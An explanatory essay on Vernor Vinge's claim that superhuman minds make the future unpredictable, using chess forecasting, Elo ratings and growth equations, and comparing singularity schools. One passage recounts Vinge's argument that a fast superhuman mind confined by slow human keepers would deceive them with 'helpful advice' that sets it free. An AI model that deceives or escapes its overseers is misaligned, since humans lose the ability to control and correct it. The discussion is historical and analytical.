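# Unpredictability as a Mark of Superhuman Intelligence: Vinge's Horizon and the Limits of Predicting Smarter Minds

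## What does it mean to say a mind cannot be predicted?

Many writers on artificial intelligence hold that a mind smarter than any human would act in ways humans cannot foresee, and some treat this unpredictability as the mark of such a mind. The idea owes most to the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, whose *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded". Later writers claimed more narrowly that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's exact actions but may well foresee their outcome. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes this narrower view.

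Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what "predict" means, as chess illustrates. Suppose a club player faces a grandmaster. She does not know her opponent's next move, and she may not know the plan behind it. She can know one without the other: she might see an attack on her king coming without guessing which piece will start it, or foresee a forced recapture without knowing its purpose. She can still be nearly certain that she will lose. Even after the grandmaster has moved, she may not understand why the move works.

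A person can therefore try to predict four things (the move, the plan, the result and the reason), and can know a lot about one while knowing little about another. An observer who waits will learn the move and the result, but may still not understand the reason after the game ends. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example from outside chess. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a scheme for running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works.

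### Unpredictable to whom

The claim that nobody predicted something is a weak claim about history, since perhaps nobody tried. The claim that a particular observer cannot predict it is stronger, but it is as much about the observer as about the thing observed. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot tell which way the car will turn at any junction. The friend need not be cleverer than the visitor, and the friend's neighbour, if he were in the back seat, would probably predict every turn correctly.

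The same essay gives a more revealing example from chess. A weak player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and then that of an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. Each time he can only guess the best move he can find, so his guess is the same for both. He therefore can't judge which of the two is stronger by how hard their moves are for him to predict, but he still thinks Kasparov is more likely to win.

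"No human could predict it" is the strongest statement and needs the most care, because it doesn't specify what help the human may have. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could work out the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, by doing all its computations on paper. Someone could in principle, but not within a game or even a lifetime, and they would be carrying out Deep Blue's search rather than using their own insight into chess. Anyone who claims that no human could predict a machine's move therefore has to specify whether they mean a human at the board, one with unlimited paper, or one with a second copy of the machine. With a second copy and the same inputs, prediction can be trivial, provided the program is deterministic.

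### Forecasts, calibration and surprise

A forecaster can predict a chess move by assigning a probability to each legal move instead of naming just one. The forecast is then judged by how good those probabilities are. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and someone who knows only the rules can give each of them 5 percent. Arbital calls this kind of forecast "guaranteed to be well-calibrated".

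A forecaster is calibrated if events that it repeatedly gives a probability p happen with a frequency of about p (*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, 2026). The uniform guess, which gives every legal move the same probability, is always calibrated, whether the player is Deep Blue or a child. When there are 20 legal moves, it gives each one a 5 percent chance, and exactly one of the 20, or 5 percent, is played.

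A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster who always reports an event's overall frequency, and who may be perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone with a decision to make. Knowledge doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) includes the case of a predictor that separates the two outcomes well but gives low probabilities that are too high and high ones that are too low. A tiny change in a forecast can also ruin its calibration. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, a forecaster who says "50 percent heads, 50 percent tails" is calibrated, since half of his 50-percent statements come true. If he says 49.9 and 50.1 instead, he is badly calibrated, because the outcome he rates at 49.9 percent now happens 99 percent of the time.

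Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed judging forecasts by both calibration and sharpness. A good forecast is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, meaning that it concentrates its probability on as few outcomes as calibration allows. The uniform guess is calibrated but has no sharpness.

Surprisal puts a number on how unexpected an event was. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the standard definition, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had assigned to the event:

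$$S(x) = -\log P(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Under the uniform guess, each of the 20 moves has a probability of 1/20, so any move White plays has a surprisal of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) equates 4 bits with 16 equally likely outcomes, and cites research in which people were most comfortable with 2 to 3 bits, or four to eight equally likely choices.

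The entropy of a forecast is its expected surprisal, calculated from the forecast's own probabilities. Suppose a better-informed forecaster puts 50 percent on one move and divides the rest evenly among the other 19, and she is calibrated, so her favourite comes up half the time. Her surprisal is 1 bit when it does and about 5.2 bits when it does not, which averages 3.1. That is 1.2 bits less than for the uniform guess, and the difference measures what she knows about the player. Predictability is therefore a matter of degree. A stronger opponent need not leave the forecaster totally ignorant, and "unpredictable" can mean anything from her being slightly less than certain of the move to her knowing only which moves are legal.

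Small uncertainties about single moves also add up quickly over a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) used Stockfish, a chess program whose weaker settings choose slightly inferior moves at random. Over 100,000 games, the entropy of the position after White's tenth move was 16.607 bits. This is almost the maximum that 100,000 games can yield, about 16.610 bits, because nearly every game reached a different position. The true entropy must be at least that high and may be much higher.

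Surprisal measures how badly a forecast fitted a choice, not how good the choice was. The chess site Lichess discusses a game in which the grandmaster Teimour Radjabov reached a position where 430 of 462 earlier games had continued with a pawn move to b4. Radjabov moved his bishop to b7. If past frequencies serve as the forecast, the pawn move would have carried about 0.1 bits of surprisal, and the bishop move carried at least 3.8. Radjabov lost, although his troubles began only later in the game. An observer weaker than the player may be unable to tell whether such a move was brilliant or poor.

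### Ratings that predict results

For the result of a game, chess has a forecasting tool that ignores the moves altogether. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a system that gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers yields an expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the expected score, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, spell out, is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. For a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by d points it is

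$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The 400 in Elo's formula is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), an exponent of one half gives an expected score of 0.76, close to 75 percent, and the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players. Elo matched the two by dividing the rating difference by 400, so that a 200-point gap gives an exponent of one half. The world federation's official regulations, FIDE (2023), use a table with slightly different values.

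| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table | Weaker player's points in 1,000 games, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1 |

A player rated 1,200 Elo points below her opponent can expect to score the equivalent of two draws in a thousand games. She can be almost certain she will lose and still be very bad at guessing which moves will beat her.

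Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against some 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2,000 and found it largely accurate. It omits the advantage of moving first, worth about 35 points, and human underdogs do somewhat better than it predicts. The errors matter most when the rating gap is large. For a player rated 2,400 who has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, the formula gives an expected score of about 0.06. Berg's correction raises this to about 0.15, though he warns that Carlsen sits at the extreme end of the data. Among engines, the favourites did better than predicted. The last decimal places in the table are therefore somewhat doubtful, but the formula gets the general picture right.

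A rating gap also measures only how far one player is ahead of another, not how close either comes to perfect play. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that if every player improved by the same amount, the differences in rating would stay the same. Something like this may have happened after much stronger engines became freely available in the autumn of 2020. Draws in classical chess rose from about 24 to 28 percent of games, a pattern typical of stronger players, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed.

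### Superhuman intelligence, narrow and general

A mind is superhuman over a given range of tasks if it outperforms the best humans at them. Narrow superhuman intelligence, confined to one domain, has existed in chess for decades. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes Stockfish at its highest rated setting, 3190, as stronger than the world champion. The engines in Berg's sample have ratings from 2,901 to 3,496, against a human record of 2,882. These engines earned their ratings by playing each other, and ratings from separate pools are not strictly comparable, so Elo's formula can't reliably predict how they would score against humans. Applied anyway, it gives the best engine an expected score of 0.97 against Carlsen at his peak.

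General superhuman intelligence outperforms the best humans at nearly everything. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this standard, the machine has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, and by a wide margin. The definition is based entirely on performance and does not mention unpredictability, so anyone who thinks an ultraintelligent machine would be unpredictable has to argue for it.

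Vinge also distinguished minds that are merely faster from minds that are better. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. The distinction affects what "no human could" means. A human with enough time could presumably retrace the reasoning of a mind that was only faster, much as someone might work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman mind.

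### The singularity and the event horizon

The debate uses two images from physics that people often confuse. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that in mathematics a singularity is a point where a graphed equation heads towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The function 1/x does this at zero. Theory predicts such a point at the centre of a black hole, where gravity should crush the whole mass into a vanishingly small volume and grow without limit. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory has failed there, not as a description of the centre.

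The event horizon, by contrast, is a boundary around the centre, inside which not even light can travel outward. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, it is a sphere about 3 kilometres in radius. Nobody outside can see anything that happens inside, and nothing that enters ever returns. Yet the equations still work at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Astronomers outside can also work out the black hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars.

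At a singularity the model breaks down for every observer, but at an event horizon the model still holds, and an observer's position limits what they can see. The event horizon thesis claims that humans cannot predict the future beyond the creation of smarter-than-human minds, just as observers outside a horizon cannot see past it. A horizon also prevents anything that crosses it from returning, which would correspond to a separate claim that the change could never be undone. Neither claim implies the other, since an irreversible change could lead to a future that is easy to forecast.

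## What did Vernor Vinge claim, and how did he come to it?

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction, well before he argued for it as a thesis. According to Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, he was still a teenager in the early 1960s when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been surgically raised to about a human's level and whose brain has a wireless link to a huge database. By mistake he gains access to the United States government's main database, and he asks for everything in it. A human author can write such a hero because Norman, however much he knows, thinks about as well as the reader does.

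The natural sequel was a story about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge considered it the "important" story but never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

An author has to supply whatever a character thinks. Crime writers can spend a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, so they can write characters who think faster than they do. But extra time doesn't help if the author could never reach the character's ideas. Vinge recalled the episode in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He wrote that straightforward extrapolation of technology had tipped him over an abyss, and that history itself would one day reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". In another line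 that Leggiere excerpts, he wrote that the most a writer could do was "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge".

Vinge spent much of his career finding ways to write about futures he could still describe. He told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he liked both scientifically careful fiction and grand galactic histories, but the two had come into conflict because interstellar empires now seemed to belong after the human era. One solution was a disaster big enough to set technology back to a level he could describe. Another was to change the laws of nature. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where physics limits how intelligent anything can be. Earth lies in a Slow Zone that permits only modest AI, and godlike minds live far away in the Transcend. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers use stasis fields to reach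 the far future and find that an evolving humanity left Earth long ago.

### The centre of a black hole

Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He followed it with a short column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

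People often move this simile from the centre of the black hole to its edge. A press account excerpted in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says Vinge compared the event to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", and credits the comparison to his 1993 paper, which does not mention black holes. The mistake is understandable, because Vinge's explanations usually fit the edge, or event horizon, better than the centre, where the theory itself fails. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", which leaves open that people on the other side could know it quite well. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) reported a hope common among those who want to enhance human minds, that anyone who grew smarter along the way might find the transition "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions".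 He doubted that this route was safe but did not dispute the reasoning. That reasoning fits a horizon better than a failed theory, because a better vantage point would not repair the theory.

### The argument of the 1993 paper

Ten years after the column, Vinge set out the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

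- computers that "wake up" and surpass humans
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that a person with a computer counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, which is fair if the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the four had an even chance of success. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 50 percent. Vinge said that the first three depended on better computer hardware, and in a 2003 note, printed in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added that the fourth did too, though indirectly. On these assumptions, the chance would therefore be somewhere between 50 and 94 percent.

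Vinge based his date on the same hardware trend, which had been steady for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge then draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change on real creatures. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans left other animals. They would also speed up the design of still better machines. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might then arrive within a century, and Vinge concludes that existing models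 "must be discarded".

The analogy supports only a weaker conclusion. If progress speeds up a thousandfold, forecasters have less time to notice and correct their mistakes, and forecasts tied to dates will go badly wrong. But speed alone does not make a process unpredictable, since a chemist can say what an explosion will leave behind even though it is over in a fraction of a second.

Vinge cited his own profession as evidence that foresight fails. Writers of hard science fiction, who try to stay true to science, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Their testimony is honest, but novelists have unusual needs, because they must know what their characters want and say to each other. Someone forecasting energy use doesn't need those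 details and might see well past the point where a novelist has to stop.

### Why a faster mind is not enough

Vinge's better argument comes later in the paper and rests on his distinction between weak superhumanity, which is only a matter of speed, and strong superhumanity. He introduces the faster mind while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that one day for the masters gives the prisoner about 2,700 years to think. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

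The example works because readers can imagine being the prisoner. They can guess that the prisoner wants to escape and will try to deceive the guards, though the particular trick may surprise everyone. Similarly, a weakly superhuman mind could beat its human keepers even if other humans could still infer a lot about what it would do.

That resource disappears with strong superhumanity. Vinge's sped-up dog cannot imagine itself in its owner's position. He added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before being sped up might be different, so the obstacle is how a mind is built rather than how long it runs. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed only the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

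His own guesses start with communication. Strongly superhuman minds could share thoughts much faster than humans do through speech and writing, and then "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Even a human who simply wanted to live forever would also have to change. A mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to keep growing, and it might end up with little in common with the person it had been. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview (Kelly, 1995), Vinge compares a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, where the water is still quite blue, then into a swimming pool, where a trace of blue remains, and finally into the Atlantic Ocean.

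In the paper, Vinge says that the ordinary frame of good and evil assumes "isolated, immutable minds". Once people can divide and combine, it is hard to say who owes a debt or who has died, and thinking faster would not settle these questions. Yet these are fairly detailed forecasts about a world he elsewhere calls unknowable. He also expected that world to keep a use for minds of about human ability, perhaps as components of larger ones. He seems to have been fairly confident about some of its structure but unable to say what living in it would be like or how anyone should judge it.

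### Three claims in one word

When Vinge calls the future unknowable, he can mean at least three things: that it is hard to extrapolate because past trends stop being a guide, that nobody can predict what its inhabitants will do, or that their world would make no sense to a human who saw it. In the *Omni* column, he makes the first and third claims within two sentences, writing that the world "will pass far beyond our understanding" and that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future becomes impossible. He makes the second in a 2001 interview with *Locus*, a science-fiction magazine, where he reasons that the future would be in some sense unknowable "since the creative impetus would not be from us".

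Each of these can be true without the others. Nobody can reliably extrapolate a share price a year ahead, but everyone will understand the price when that day comes. A chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves still understands the game. Sailors could predict the time of high water centuries before anyone could explain the tides.

Vinge's evidence is therefore spread unevenly across his claims. The novelists' opaque wall bears mostly on extrapolation, while the examples of the dog and the merging selves bear on intelligibility. He offers little for the claim about actions beyond the remark that someone else will be doing the inventing, although this is the claim that later writers took up and made precise.

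Vinge also varied how strongly he stated the claim. In the interview with Kelly, things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". To Blaschke he first said "intrinsically unknowable", then allowed that what came afterwards was "probably unknown from our perspective". He added that aliens who had passed through their own singularity would be "significantly more unintelligible" than those who had not, which treats intelligibility as a matter of degree. In the 1987 note he had been much more hopeful, calling for "new models". Some of his strongest statements came late, so he was not steadily retreating from the claim. He seems to have held one picture firmly without worrying much about how to word it.

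### What von Neumann may have said

Vinge was not the first to apply the word "singularity" to history. Ulam (1958), a friend and colleague of the mathematician John von Neumann, recalled in the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this acceleration made it look as if "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

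Later writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann. Ulam's sentence doesn't quite do so. It begins "One conversation centered on", and it leaves open which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known its technical sense. The singularity of 1/x at zero is fairly tame, and an essential singularity is much wilder. Near zero, and with complex numbers allowed, the function

$$f(x) = e^{1/x}$$

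takes every value except zero infinitely often, however small a neighbourhood of the point one looks at. Getting closer gives no hint of where the function is heading. If the two mathematicians meant the term strictly, they had a stronger image of unpredictability than a curve that shoots upward, but Ulam gives no sign of whether they did.

On the next page Ulam describes how von Neumann made political forecasts. His detailed knowledge of history led him to extend the past into the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved "amazingly correct". After the war he wrongly thought that another catastrophe was extremely likely and almost immediate.

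When Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, he wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge had a different view: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He told *Locus* that he and von Neumann agreed that the outcome was unknowable but differed over the cause, which for Vinge was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human". If the world merely changed too fast to follow, people might understand it again once it slowed down or they had time to study it. On Vinge's account, no amount of study would let people understand a world shaped by superhuman intelligence, at least as humans are now.

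### Why "singularity"?

Vinge returned to his choice of the word "singularity" in 2005, at a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the analogy with mathematics was with a place where the rules profoundly change, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he took the idea that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances". This comparative claim is much easier to defend than complete unknowability. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave the mathematical meaning more exactly as "a place where some regularity property is lost". A curve with a sharp corner fits this description because it has no well-defined slope at the corner, though nothing there is infinite and the curve continues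 normally afterwards.

In the April talk, Vinge also advised his audience to prepare for an uncertain future by working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. He warned them against trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and against any single grand projection. His own four scenarios were the collapse of computing, a levelling-off in which programmers maintain old software forever, the singularity, and a state that uses computers to enforce its laws everywhere. He admitted that such a set could not cover every surprise. He used the line "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management" to introduce his description of software after the singularity.

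Vinge thought the amount of warning people would get depended on the speed of the change. In the 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to superhuman control lasts a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" of decades or even more than a century. A hard takeoff would be like an avalanche and very hard to plan for, while a soft one would allow planning and experiment. He later added that people might not agree on when a soft takeoff had begun or ended. This slower change is hard to reconcile with his language of 1993. If it takes fifty years, people can revise their models many times, and there may be no single moment at which they have to discard them.

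### The singularity that does not happen

Vinge took the possibility that he was wrong seriously. By 2003 he thought that the strongest objection to his forecast was the difficulty of software: people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organize it. He summed this up in a half-joking law, which makes the best possible effectiveness of software, E, proportional to the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

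$$E \propto \log H$$

If what software can do grows with the logarithm of computing power, then going from a thousand units of computing power to a million doubles it, and doubling it again takes a trillion units. Even if hardware kept improving exponentially, software would improve only linearly.

Vinge (2007) devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to this outcome. He gave it at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years. He defined the singularity as the arrival of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", after which events would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Long-term planning for a singularity future was therefore pointless "almost by definition", he argued, so only the other futures were worth planning for. In one of them, large software projects fail more and more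 spectacularly, and buyers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, then ends for lack of customers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering about their retirement homes, asking where the singularity is. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future.

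He said the same in 2010, when friends were asking him whether things were on schedule, and he kept his dates. Asked whether anyone now knew more about the world after the Singularity, Vinge answered no, because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He thought people might well know more about the years leading up to it. His favourite precedent had always been the rise of humans among the animals, but the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago, now seemed a closer comparison, because several kinds of new mind might arrive together. Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

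### The forecast in December 2026

The early half of the forecast was correct, since nobody created a superhuman general intelligence before 2005, and the later deadline is still four years away. The event has not happened by the demanding 2007 definition, because no machine yet surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

The economist John Quiggin doubts that superhuman AI is close. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) puts it twenty years away, "like fusion power", which echoes Platt's old complaint. His argument, first made in a 2005 book review, is about demand for computing. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it. If the price halves and they buy more than twice as much, total spending rises and computing takes a growing share of the economy. For decades, the fall in price and the rise in purchases have roughly cancelled out. This is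 a good reason to doubt that AI must come to dominate the economy, but it is little help in predicting when a machine might outthink people, which depends on what engineers can build.

He is also less certain than his fusion joke suggests. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), published six weeks later, describes two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and take over the economy. In the other, AI radically transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves others largely unchanged. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" for now, but says no one can tell for sure.

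The symptoms Vinge listed for his Age of Failed Dreams give doubters less support. In that scenario, humans still do the programming and demand for computing dries up. Quiggin, the sceptic, describes coding as ripe for transformation and says demand is growing fast, though perhaps not fast enough to repay investors. A levelling-off could still come before 2030, but as of December 2026 the evidence on both points is against it.

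If the singularity arrives on time, Vinge's date will have been right, but that won't settle whether anyone could have known what lay beyond it. Vinge was not perfectly consistent on this point. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket to any time, he chose fifty years ahead, which would be 2045. He reckoned that by then either the singularity would have happened or it would be clear why it couldn't. "Either way, I gain good information", he said, and he thought it might be profitable if he chose to come back.

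## How does the horizon differ from accelerating change and the intelligence explosion?

The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the word "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts his prediction that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Vinge also based his date on a trend, but he stopped at the arrival of superhuman minds, while Kurzweil extended his trends about sixteen years past human-level AI.

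Yudkowsky (2007) sets out these differences in a short blog post, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. For each school, he gives a core claim, a bolder "strong claim" and a few advocates.

The school of accelerating change holds that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. Technology helps people make more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago. The school's core claim is only that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler as advocates.

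Yudkowsky names only Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind and far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Deep Blue's chess moves, and that the future after such minds appear is therefore "absolutely unpredictable".

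Good and Yudkowsky argue for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computers wired to their brains would probably use their new abilities to design better wiring. In the strong version of the claim, this loop accelerates like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

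### How the strong claims collide

Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict each other, while the three core claims support each other. If change is accelerating, smarter minds may arrive sooner than people expect. Once they exist, they can improve themselves, and a world they have remade is likely to be very strange.

His example of a conflict is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's Law. Suppose a forecaster in 2007 assumes that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. That gives 46 doublings in the 92 years to 2099, so she expects chips to have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, times as many components. If smarter-than-human machines arrive at the start of 2045, the last 27 of those doublings come after that date, and she is assuming that minds more capable than any human engineer will improve chips at the same pace human engineers did.

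A believer in the strong intelligence explosion will think her forecast is far too cautious. If the new designers need only a month for each doubling, they will finish the remaining 27 in the spring of 2047, about half a century earlier than she predicts. A believer in the strong horizon rejects both dates, because each forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter mind will do. Such minds might replace chips with something nobody has thought of, or they might have no use for more computing.

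The 2099 forecast puts accelerating change in conflict with the other two schools. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the conflict between the horizon and the intelligence explosion, but it follows from his definitions. Saying that a superhuman mind will design a smarter one is a prediction about what it will do with its intelligence. If its choices were absolutely unpredictable, it might equally well decline, and then no explosion would follow. Milder versions of the three schools are compatible. Someone might trust the curve of accelerating change until superhuman minds arrive, expect rapid self-improvement afterwards, and admit to knowing almost nothing about what the improved minds will build.

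### Two kinds of growth

Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion both produce steep curves, and over a short stretch of data the two can look alike. They differ in how long each doubling takes. Let I be the level of intelligence or technology and t the time in years. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the level already reached:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI, \qquad I(t) = I_0 e^{ct}$$

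The doubling time is constant at (ln 2)/c. With c = 0.05, or 5 percent a year, I doubles about every 13.9 years, whether it starts at one or at a billion. The curve keeps getting steeper, but its value is finite on every date.

A stronger feedback loop makes progress more than twice as fast whenever intelligence doubles:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k, \qquad k > 1$$

Dividing both sides by I^k and integrating gives

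$$I(t) = \left[I_0^{\,1-k} - (k-1)ct\right]^{-1/(k-1)}$$

The quantity in the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

$$t^* = \frac{I_0^{\,1-k}}{(k-1)c}$$

As t approaches t*, I grows without limit. With k = 2, c = 0.05 and a starting level of 1, the formula reduces to I(t) = 1/(1 − 0.05t), and t* is 20 years. The first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5 and the one after that 2.5. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

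| Years | Exponential growth (k = 1) | Runaway growth (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no finite value |

Both curves start out growing at 5 percent a year. After a decade they have reached 1.6 and 2 times their starting values, and an observer with noisy data might not be able to tell which one the world was following.

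*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) uses the same growth law to model knowledge. Some economists rule out k above 1 because knowledge would then become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, since a model may fit the present well and stop applying before it reaches infinity. One of his examples is a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which larger populations produce more inventors and inventions allow more people to live. The population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so k is 2. Actual population growth departed from this kind of hyperbolic curve in the 1970s.

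*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people, including the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford observed that adding a simple resistive term to a growth equation removes any singularity. In the example above, subtracting 0.0005I³ from the growth rate makes I level off at 100 instead of running to infinity. But until I reaches 4, the extra term reduces the growth rate by no more than 4 percent, so the early data would give little warning of the ceiling.

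An intelligence explosion doesn't strictly require k to exceed 1. Yudkowsky's condition is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 13,800 in the hundredth generation. If it is 0.9, the process dies out after ten improvements in all, including the first. If every generation takes the same time, the first case is ordinary exponential growth. It resembles the runaway equation only if the generations also get shorter, which Yudkowsky expects because design work would move from the speed of neurons to that of transistors.

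Kurzweil doesn't strictly assume a constant doubling time either. In Sandberg's summary of his "law of accelerating returns", successful technologies attract more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Doublings come faster and faster, but the curve still has a finite value on every date, so shorter doubling times alone don't prove that a runaway has begun.

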